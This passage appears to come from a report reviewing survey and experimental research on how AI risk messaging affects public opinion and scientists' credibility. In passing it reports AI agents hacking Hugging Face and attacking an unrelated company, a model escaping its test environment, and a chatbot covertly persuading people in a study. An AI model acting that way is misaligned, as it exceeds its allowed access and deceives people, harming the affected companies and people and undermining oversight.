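A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three or four would look significant by chance alone.

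Only one of the seven results supports the idea that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. After reading such warnings, people thought immediate harms would be 0.42 points less serious, but this result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on the unadjusted p-value, the third experiment could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.4. The clearest result is evidence against the idea, because people in the first experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm after reading about catastrophe.

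This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction makes the public care less about bias or fraud. Because the control group read nothing, it leaves open whether stories about extinction take news space from other stories about AI. It also leaves open whether they take up legislators' time.

### Articles about everyday harms and benefits

Longer texts can shift opinions more. In an experiment in May 2024 with 3,165 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an article of the same length on how AI could harm them. The control group read only a definition of AI. Participants then rated AI's likely effects on a seven-point scale. The alarming article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the hopeful one raised it by 0.40.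 Support for further AI development fell by 0.67 points after the alarming article and rose by 0.24 after the hopeful one.

These differences from the control group may be slightly misleading. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could not happen in the control group. The people who remained in the other groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI. Comparing the two groups that read articles is safer because both faced the same rule. Their ratings of AI's effects afterward differed by 1.2 points, a fifth of the scale.

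Message length probably matters. In an earlier experiment, participants saw a single sentence with some pictures. Support for developing AI was 59% after a hopeful sentence, 55% after one saying AI "could spell the end of humanity", and 58% with no message.

Brodeur and colleagues, who tested messages about AI's effects on the environment, also found large changes in belief. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message made people's view of AI's environmental effects 29 points worse, and the positive message made it 21 points better. Policy views changed much less. Support for regulating AI companies rose by 5 points after the negative message and fell by 4 points after the positive one, though the fall could have been due to chance.

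Similarly, the alarming article in the May 2024 experiment raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on beliefs. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the proportion was about a fifth. One likely reason for the smaller effect on support is that most people already want regulation, which leaves fewer to persuade. The control group in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment averaged 42 on the regulation question, well above the neutral answer of 0.

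Hopeful messages did not clearly reduce support for regulation in either experiment. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, though, the positive message raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. An industry campaign that praises AI may therefore win public money for it more easily than it can reduce support for regulation.

The alarming article in the May 2024 experiment also made readers slightly less inclined to think that science solves problems, and more inclined to think that it replaces old problems with new ones, a side effect that scientists may not want. The hopeful article had no clear effect on this question.

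### Hope that the danger can be managed

Hopeful messages about AI can focus on its benefits or on ways to reduce its dangers. A master's dissertation tested the second kind in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read an article explaining how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One article emphasized the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third began with fear and ended with hope. A fourth group served as the control.

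The frightening article raised people's estimate of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The mixed article had the next largest effect, and the hopeful one had the smallest.

The most effective tone depended on the policy. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article did slightly better than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. The frightening article worked best at building support for a six-month pause in AI development.

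It makes sense that fear would raise support for a pause more than for a regulator, since people who think the danger is manageable have a reason to want a regulator and less reason to want a pause. But the student wrote only one article in each tone, so another difference between the texts could explain the results. The student also tested many outcomes without firm predictions and called the work "highly imperfect". Lightspeed Grants, which has funded work on reducing existential risk, supported the study.

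### What happens when readers see the other side?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues at New York University and Boston University had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on AI's catastrophic risks and major harms to society, and surveyed them before and after. After reading, people saw AI's effect on society as less positive and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their expectations about whether humans would lose control of AI did not clearly change, but the questions on this differed before and after the reading, and 97 people are too few to detect a small change.

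The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for scientists who ask for mandatory safety tests. A reader who concludes that tests don't work might support a stricter measure, such as a pause, or might give up on regulation altogether. Hou and colleagues did not ask readers which of these responses they had.

Their main experiment, with 718 other participants, compared descriptions of AI in human terms with descriptions that avoided such terms. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. This is some evidence against Emily Bender and her co-authors' objection that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" mislead the public, but years of exposure could still have an effect.

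Readers in most of these experiments saw only one side. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows the effect of this in informal polls by AI Impacts, which also surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

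When an earlier version of the poll listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 did not change them. The sample is tiny and AI Impacts calls its polling "scrappy", but a reversal this large suggests that experiments presenting only one side exaggerate how much a warning changes minds in public, where someone like Yann LeCun will usually answer it.

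AI Impacts also included a dummy argument among its eleven arguments for AI risk, saying only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, so people's own reports of what persuades them are unreliable. *Effective AI Outreach*, a proposal for public campaigns, relied on such reports in a pilot where 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks had made them more concerned. In AI Impacts' main poll, participants had to give an estimate twice, and only a fifth raised it. The two studies used different materials, but it is also much easier to say you feel more concerned than to raise an estimate.

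### Jobs and children against extinction

Campaigners also want to know which danger to talk about. To test this, in October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set as a reason to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

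Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most population groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from calling every message important, but it only ranks messages against each other. Someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have to choose some as the least compelling, so even the lowest-ranked message may be persuasive. The study also had no control group and did not require anyone to sign or send anything. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can sharply lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

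Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, which cast doubt on the top ranking of messages about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely saw a threat to it as a political issue, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about children scored almost equally well however the authors worded them, which makes that result more dependable. Two of the paper's four authors work for Seismic, and the paper argues for campaigns on everyday harms, so a replication by someone with no stake in the result would be useful.

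The survey also took place nine months before AI agents hacked Hugging Face. The research firm Engagious was testing messages when details of the hack came out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on "dial tests" in which groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script.

The first script, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in mid-August, Engagious replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

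The incident is the most likely reason for the change, but the comparison does not prove it, because Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script. It had dropped a claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had not worked because users did not think this was true of themselves, and added an admission that the dangers sound like science fiction. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Focus groups are usually small, and their members influence each other.

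Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so scientists who campaign for such policies may not need to persuade voters that AI could kill everyone. The final list included incident reporting, government testing and an emergency off switch. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

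Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants did not believe its claims about rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious was looking for the best argument for safety rules and wrote this script as the opposing case, so it may not have been the strongest case an optimist could make.

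*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a guide to "winning the AI argument" by the consultancy Teneo, reports a pollster's randomised test of messages on 2,004 adults in Britain. A promise of shorter waiting times and better service in the National Health Service was more persuasive than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. This held across age groups and political divides.

Optimists and pessimists seem to have the same problem, because people respond more readily to a shorter hospital queue or a real break-in than to the end of disease or of humanity. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a similar pattern among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who each read one story about AI's dangers. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about large numbers of people.

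### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to an audience that had chosen to attend an hour-long event. He talked for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

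The 89 participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only stay in the same range or jump to another.

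Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This suggests that a talk works mainly by introducing arguments people have not heard, and that repeating it to the same audience would have much less effect. Ten experts are too few to show that such talks make experts less worried.

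The study has serious weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and was already unusually worried. About half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the comparison, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. The study had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker may also give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Soares, whose persuasiveness the study measured, is also a co-author and helped interpret the results.

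The organisers could easily run a better test by giving tickets by lottery to half of the applicants and surveying all of them a month later. This would show whether the talk itself changed anyone's mind for longer than an evening, though not how it would affect people who would never apply.

### Why do people resist warnings about extinction?

In 2023 a research team showed Americans a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which puts the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the written explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

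| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The statement's wording may have provoked the most common objection. The statement compared AI with nuclear war to convey how serious the danger is, and many people rejected the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others said climate change was more urgent. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). Some of these people might well support safety rules, since a problem can deserve a law without being as bad as nuclear war.

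The objection that AI is not yet a threat helps explain Engagious' results. A break-in that has already happened partly answers this objection, whereas an executive's prediction does not, because it is also about the future. Events may have weakened the objection since 2023, when one respondent pointed out that Siri could not even take dictation reliably. The objection that people will always control AI because they program it is also harder to defend after agents attacked a company unrelated to their task.

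Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, and may invent a sensible one when asked. Trippenbach and colleagues propose three causes that people would be unlikely to mention:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to what they already believe.
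- **Misjudging exponential growth.** Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Someone who expects it to grow each year by the same amount as in the first year will expect it to be only 11 times as large. AI that speeds up its own improvement may therefore seem less urgent than it is.
- **Lack of personal connection.** People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a takeover by machines.

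Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Other studies do not support all three equally.

The first explanation, that reminders of death make most people dismiss a warning, fits the evidence worst. If it were right, the frightening article in the dissertation should not have raised readers' estimates of the risk more than the hopeful one did. The public has also paid close attention to some deaths linked to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI suicide" far exceeded searches for "AI extinction" after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death in August 2025. A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own. Even so, the wish to avoid thinking about death cannot be a general barrier to alarming messages.

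People may think dangerous AI is far away because they misjudge growth, but giving them an earlier date does not seem to be enough to alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which Menon and Zhang told participants that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest. Either they did not believe the forecast or the date did not matter much to them. The experiment concerned jobs, so a forecast of superintelligence might have a different effect.

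The third explanation has the best support. It fits the success of messages about jobs and children, the stronger effect of stories about identifiable victims, and an experiment on subjects other than AI risk. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under different policies, which made distant risks feel closer. On satellite cybersecurity, their policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations more than those of people who read an ordinary short scenario. A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary from person to person, and half of one is a large effect for a single message. On science funding the difference was only 0.16, so how much a personal story changes opinions about policy depends on the subject.

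### From concern to action

Almost all of this research measures what people say. In the dissertation experiment, the frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say that they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative message reduced people's stated intention to use AI by 9 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive message did not raise that intention, but it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

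Making people more concerned does not always make them more willing to act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 people in the United Kingdom to test which AI harms make people willing to act and not merely concerned. According to Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, the critical finding was that making an issue salient does not necessarily mobilise people. Safe to Say offers no evidence of its own on this point, since it tests messages on simulated audiences. But the finding agrees with the climate policy experiment described earlier, in which information alone did not lead people to act.

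The effects may also fade quickly. These experiments mostly measured opinions within minutes of the message, when it was fresh and nobody had yet argued against it. A field experiment on another subject suggests that persuasion may achieve little in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing one side of the debate over a universal basic income, with little effect on people's views. The experiment does not show how fast the effect of a single message fades. But most people come across warnings about AI in scattered pieces over weeks or months, and such exposure may leave their opinions almost unchanged.

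Awareness that AI could cause human extinction seems to last longer than alarm about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, has repeatedly surveyed about 300 Americans, asking them to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% after the incidents and warnings of summer 2026. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race fell during part of this period, so more people had evidently learned of the possible threat without becoming more worried about it.

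The last rise, of 10 points, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Observatory's surveys cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of the scientists' warnings about them. Engagious' results suggest that the two work best together, because an incident makes scientists' warnings credible, and the warnings explain why a minor incident matters.

For scientists who want a law, the evidence favours describing something that has happened and then naming a specific remedy. Fear raises people's estimates of the danger and increases support for a pause. When the proposal is a regulator or an incident register, fear has no clear advantage over confidence that the remedy will work. Optimism about AI's benefits makes people like the technology more and support spending on it, but in these experiments it did not stop them wanting rules. It is still unknown whether these effects last a month,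 but researchers could find out cheaply by contacting the same participants again.

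## Does taking a position cost scientists their credibility?

Many researchers stay out of policy debates because they fear that campaigning will reduce the public's trust in them. Experiments, mostly about climate change and Covid-19, suggest that this fear is partly justified. Scientists lost little or no credibility when they called for action or backed a widely accepted policy, but they did lose credibility when they backed a divisive policy, were arrested at a protest or sided with a political party. People trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, although their views of AI scientists have depended much less on party loyalty.

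### How far people trust AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. About 1,500 to 1,700 people answered each survey, rating 13 statements from 1 to 5. The paper groups the statements into five measures: credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, correction of mistakes, and benefit to the respondent and the country. AI scientists had the worst overall rating. The table gives some of the averages, with higher numbers more favorable to the scientists on every measure.

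| Statement about | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI scientists did worst on unintended consequences, part of the prudence measure, and Walter and colleagues think this concern explains the low overall rating. But AI scientists trailed by about as much on trustworthiness. Respondents mostly accepted that AI scientists are competent, but doubted that they are careful or share ordinary people's values. These opinions barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had started using AI.

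A low rating for the field doesn't necessarily hurt the credibility of the scientists who warn about it. Someone who believes Geoffrey Hinton's warnings has good reason to say that AI science causes unintended consequences. The survey asked about AI scientists as a group, so it cannot show whether people trust those who campaign for restrictions more or less than those who build the systems.

Politics affected ratings of AI scientists much less than ratings of climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists, but only 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2025. Dror Walter, the lead author, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's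 *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet". Since the last of these surveys, in February 2025, Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on how serious AI's risks are, so opinions of AI scientists may have divided too.

Polls from 2026 show much more trust in independent experts than in companies. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

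People are also suspicious of the rules that companies propose. In June 2026, 43% of the 1,690 adults surveyed for Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) thought such proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 15% thought they served the public and the companies equally, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The other third did not know. Many people therefore already saw industry warnings as self-serving before the staff letter of July and Dario Amodei's essays. But when Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to answer, 30% chose the government, and 14% chose Anthropic.

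Navigator Research asked Americans in October to pick the three groups they would trust most to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency got 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. This is good news for academic scientists, but less so for the international body they called for that month. The poll may also overstate trust in scientists, because "independent experts" is an appealing description and the poll didn't name any experts or say what they wanted. People who like the idea of independent experts might trust a particular scientist less if that scientist wants to halt AI development.

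### Supporting a cause or a policy

To measure how advocacy itself affects a scientist's credibility, researchers have to show people the same scientist with and without it. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University did this in an experiment with more than 1,200 Americans, which a co-author describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given about climate change.

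The researchers tested six versions of the post, according to PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017): a recent finding, the risks of climate change, the pros and cons of several solutions, a general call for action, a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal plants, and a call to build more nuclear plants. Only the call for nuclear plants lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the loss as slight. Trust in the scientific community did not noticeably fall after any of the posts. Conservatives trusted Wilson less than liberals did, even when he only reported a finding.

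Recommending nuclear power may have hurt Wilson's credibility because nuclear power is controversial. Kotcher and colleagues also offered a simpler explanation, quoted in IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*: some people wrongly believe that nuclear plants are a major cause of climate change, so they think a scientist who recommends nuclear power as a solution doesn't know the subject.

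Several members of the same team then tested the effect of controversy directly in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). In the study, 2,453 Americans read a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions only gave information about the danger. Others added a mild proposal, such as a law requiring signs about hand washing, or a strict one, such as a law requiring every American to get an annual flu shot. A separate group had rated how controversial each proposal was. The table shows how the strict proposals changed Wilson's credibility compared with information alone, using corrected figures from Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019).

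| Subject | Controversy of the strict proposal (1 to 5) | Change in credibility (scale of 1 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 4.10 | −0.38 |
| Climate change | 3.82 | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Marijuana | 3.50 | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Severe weather | 3.17 | +0.26 |

The most controversial proposal lowered Wilson's credibility and the least controversial one raised it. Four topics are too few to establish a rule, but the mild proposals fit the same pattern. None of them clearly hurt his credibility, and on climate change and severe weather they made him more credible than information alone did. People may think better of a scientist who describes a danger and then suggests a sensible response.

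If the same holds for AI, scientists who ask for independent safety standards risk very little credibility, since a large majority of Americans support such standards. A ban or a long pause is more divisive, so calling for one would probably hurt their credibility more. However, none of these experiments included AI scientists, and distrust of the field could make the public either less forgiving or more grateful when an AI scientist speaks out.

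People also judge why a scientist is speaking. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a message urging people to act reduced trust among readers whom the researchers had led to expect neutral information, but increased it among readers who expected climate scientists to try to persuade them. This supports Roger Pielke's view that the problem is stealth advocacy, and that scientists who want a particular law should say so openly.

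Earlier research that Beall and colleagues cite also found that people trust university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, and that speakers gain trust when they seem to argue against their own interests. Employees who resign from an AI company to criticise it may gain trust this way. A chief executive who asks for regulation could too, but only if people believe the regulation would hurt the company, and few respondents in the Verasight poll believed this.

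### Protesting

Protests put scientists' credibility at greater risk than opinion pieces do. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, only one of whom was an activist.

In the first experiment, with 491 people, one scientist was an activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave interviews and public lectures. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. They also thought the activist was slightly more hypocritical, but agreed about equally with the two scientists' messages.

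In the second study, with 636 people, the police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway line, while the other scientist taught and did research. This time participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 8.2 for the other scientist. They also trusted the activist's whole field less, at 5.1 instead of 5.5 out of 7, and were less willing to change their own behaviour. The activist lost less credibility among people on the left and those who already trusted science.

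Even the arrested scientist kept a fairly good reputation. The comparison may also exaggerate the harm to reputation, because each participant saw an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which makes the difference stand out. Most AI protests so far, such as PauseAI's mock trial outside Google DeepMind's office, look more like the rally than the blockade. Thürmer and colleagues note that protesters may accept some loss of approval in return for news coverage or new recruits, neither of which the experiments measured.

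### Taking a party's side

Scientists lose the most credibility when they take sides between parties. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the following summer, in which a random half of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

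Among Donald Trump's supporters, learning of the endorsement reduced confidence that *Nature* is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for one short message. Their confidence that it is unbiased fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden's supporters became only slightly more confident that it is well informed. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

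The loss also affected what people did. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not heard of the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had. The variants were spreading at the time, so some people turned down health information they might have used. But the endorsement did not clearly change Trump supporters' belief in human-caused climate change, even when they read a statement about it that the survey attributed to *Nature*.

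The endorsement may also have reduced trust in scientists who had nothing to do with it. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in the journal, but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general. The original study measured trust right after people read the message, so the effect may have faded.

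Individual scientists who post about politics face a similar penalty. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics, with posts based on real tweets. The academics differed in politics, seniority, university, field and gender. Respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible.

| Politics of the academic's posts | Credibility compared with a neutral academic | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
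|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 11% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 5% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |

Strongly Republican academics were the least credible because they lost trust among both Democrats and Republicans. Democrats rated Democratic and neutral academics about equally and trusted Republican ones much less. Republicans liked moderately Republican academics but had some doubts about the most conservative ones. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. A sample of 135 journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones. They rated Democratic academics 5% less credible, but that difference could have been due to chance. Many of the journalists were liberal, so the result may not hold for the profession as a whole.

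In another task, Alabrese and colleagues kept the academic's expertise the same and varied the research the academic shared. Sharing research on a politically charged subject lowered the academic's credibility among people whose politics it went against, even when the academic expressed no party preference. So if slowing AI development becomes a Democratic cause, an AI researcher who only reports that a model escaped its test environment could lose the trust of some Republicans.

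These results help explain why campaigners want signatories from both parties. Criticising the president's AI policy is risky for scientists because people may hear it as an attack on the party that supports the policy. Scientists can reduce this risk by naming the measure they want without mentioning candidates, although no experiment described here tested whether that works for AI.

Scientists seem to overestimate how much credibility they lose with the public by taking a position. The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected a larger loss than the experiment found. *Advocacy*, which is based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes this loss from losing credibility with other scientists, who may start to doubt a colleague's objectivity. None of the public experiments measures the second loss, which could affect an AI researcher's career more than public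 opinion does. Many AI researchers attribute public concern about AI to misunderstanding, so a researcher who encourages that concern may well lose some colleagues' respect.

### Does it matter who speaks, or how many agree?

Losing credibility matters less if people pay little attention to who is speaking. Brodeur and colleagues tested this in their experiment on AI and the environment by attributing the same messages to either a scientist or a news outlet. The source made little difference. On the scale from −100 to 100, the negative message worsened people's view of AI's environmental effects by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the source clearly affected only how much people wanted a smart fridge.

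Scientists' reputations may still matter. Both versions relied on scientific authority, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. A scientist and a journalist also differ less than, say, a scientist and the head of an AI company. Warnings from company heads did not convince conservatives in the focus groups described earlier, but those groups did not hear the same words from anyone else. A better test would attribute the same warning to a university scientist, a company head, a politician from each party and a religious leader.

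Another way to use scientists' authority is to tell people how many of them agree, which communication researchers call consensus messaging. They usually explain it with the gateway belief model, in which people first learn that experts agree, then adjust their own beliefs, and finally become more willing to support action. Većkalov, Geiger, Bartoš and their co-authors tested consensus messaging on climate change in 27 countries and concluded that it corrects misperceptions and changes people's beliefs and worry without polarising them.

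Consensus messaging may also work on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants read that scientists agreed about AI. The messages made people think that agreement was more widespread. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research. Hope mattered more when people saw scientists as able to work together effectively, and beliefs mattered more when they did not.

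The researchers inferred these indirect effects from a chain of smaller changes, and such effects are possible even when overall support barely moves. The messages also promoted AI that benefits society, so the experiments do not show that a consensus about danger would be equally persuasive.

Scientists who warn about AI cannot truthfully claim a consensus on the most important points. Climate campaigners can say that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is real. In the 2023 survey, most AI researchers wanted more work on safety, but there was no consensus that AI must slow down.

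A long list of signatories doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how many people agree but not how many were asked or refused. About 400 scientists signed the October 2026 letter, few compared with the tens of thousands of AI researchers worldwide. Many who never saw the letter might support it, but an opponent can point to the size of the field, or to Yann LeCun. The public could then learn both that the danger is disputed and that the scientists who claimed otherwise were exaggerating.

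*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which reports an experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that a message about consensus teaches people about climate scientists as well as about the climate. By the same logic, someone who discovers that an AI consensus was overstated would have reason to doubt the next claim from the same source, which could do lasting damage to that source's credibility. Describing the disagreement accurately is safer, and scientists would still have a serious message, since more than half of AI researchers in 2023 saw a real chance of extremely bad outcomes.

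### Crying wolf

Scientists can also lose credibility when a danger they have warned about does not appear, and critics of AI warnings can raise this objection. If a scientist says that AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain year and it does not happen, people may ignore the next warning, even one about a danger that is close and well documented.

Environmental scientists have faced this problem before. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* describes a paper from about twenty years earlier on how climate change threatens biodiversity. The media exaggerated the paper's findings, which drew valuable attention to an underestimated threat but also risked "crying wolf" and undermining the science. Caution would have had a drawback too, because leading journals and newspapers rarely take up results with many caveats. According to the article, scientists may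 lose just as much credibility by staying silent about a threat they consider extreme.

The main reply to the cry-wolf objection is that a year without a catastrophe does not refute a warning about a small probability. Suppose a worried scientist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and a sceptic puts it at 0.01%. After three years without one, someone who initially thought each equally likely to be right should still give the worried scientist a 49% chance of being right. If the worried scientist had instead predicted a 90% chance of catastrophe within three years, the chance that they were right would now be about 9%. The objection is strong against confident predictions with a date, but weak against most of the estimates that AI researchers give in surveys.

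A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If scientists persuade a company to fix a dangerous fault, the disaster never happens, and nobody can easily tell whether it would have.

But this defence makes the warning hard to test. Decades of calm would neither refute it nor persuade anyone of it, so listeners can reasonably ask for a prediction they can check sooner, such as one of the questions with a 2030 deadline from the 2023 debate between forecasters. The public may also lose patience sooner than the probability justifies. Headlines rarely include the probability, and people may remember that a famous scientist warned of extinction long after they have forgotten that the stated chance was 5%.

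Polls give the objection some support. Between the 2023 pause letter and the end of 2024, Americans became less concerned that AI would end the human race. Fatigue with warnings could explain this, but people were also getting used to AI products, and pollsters did not ask whether they still believed scientists.

AI rose quickly among the public's priorities in the autumn of 2026, and independent experts were still the group that people trusted most to regulate it. If scientists' earlier warnings had seriously discredited them, the public should have been indifferent to the new warnings that year. This is evidence against a severe loss of trust, though not against a mild one. However, the new warnings came soon after AI agents had attacked a real company, and the attack might have made people listen even if they had grown tired of warnings.

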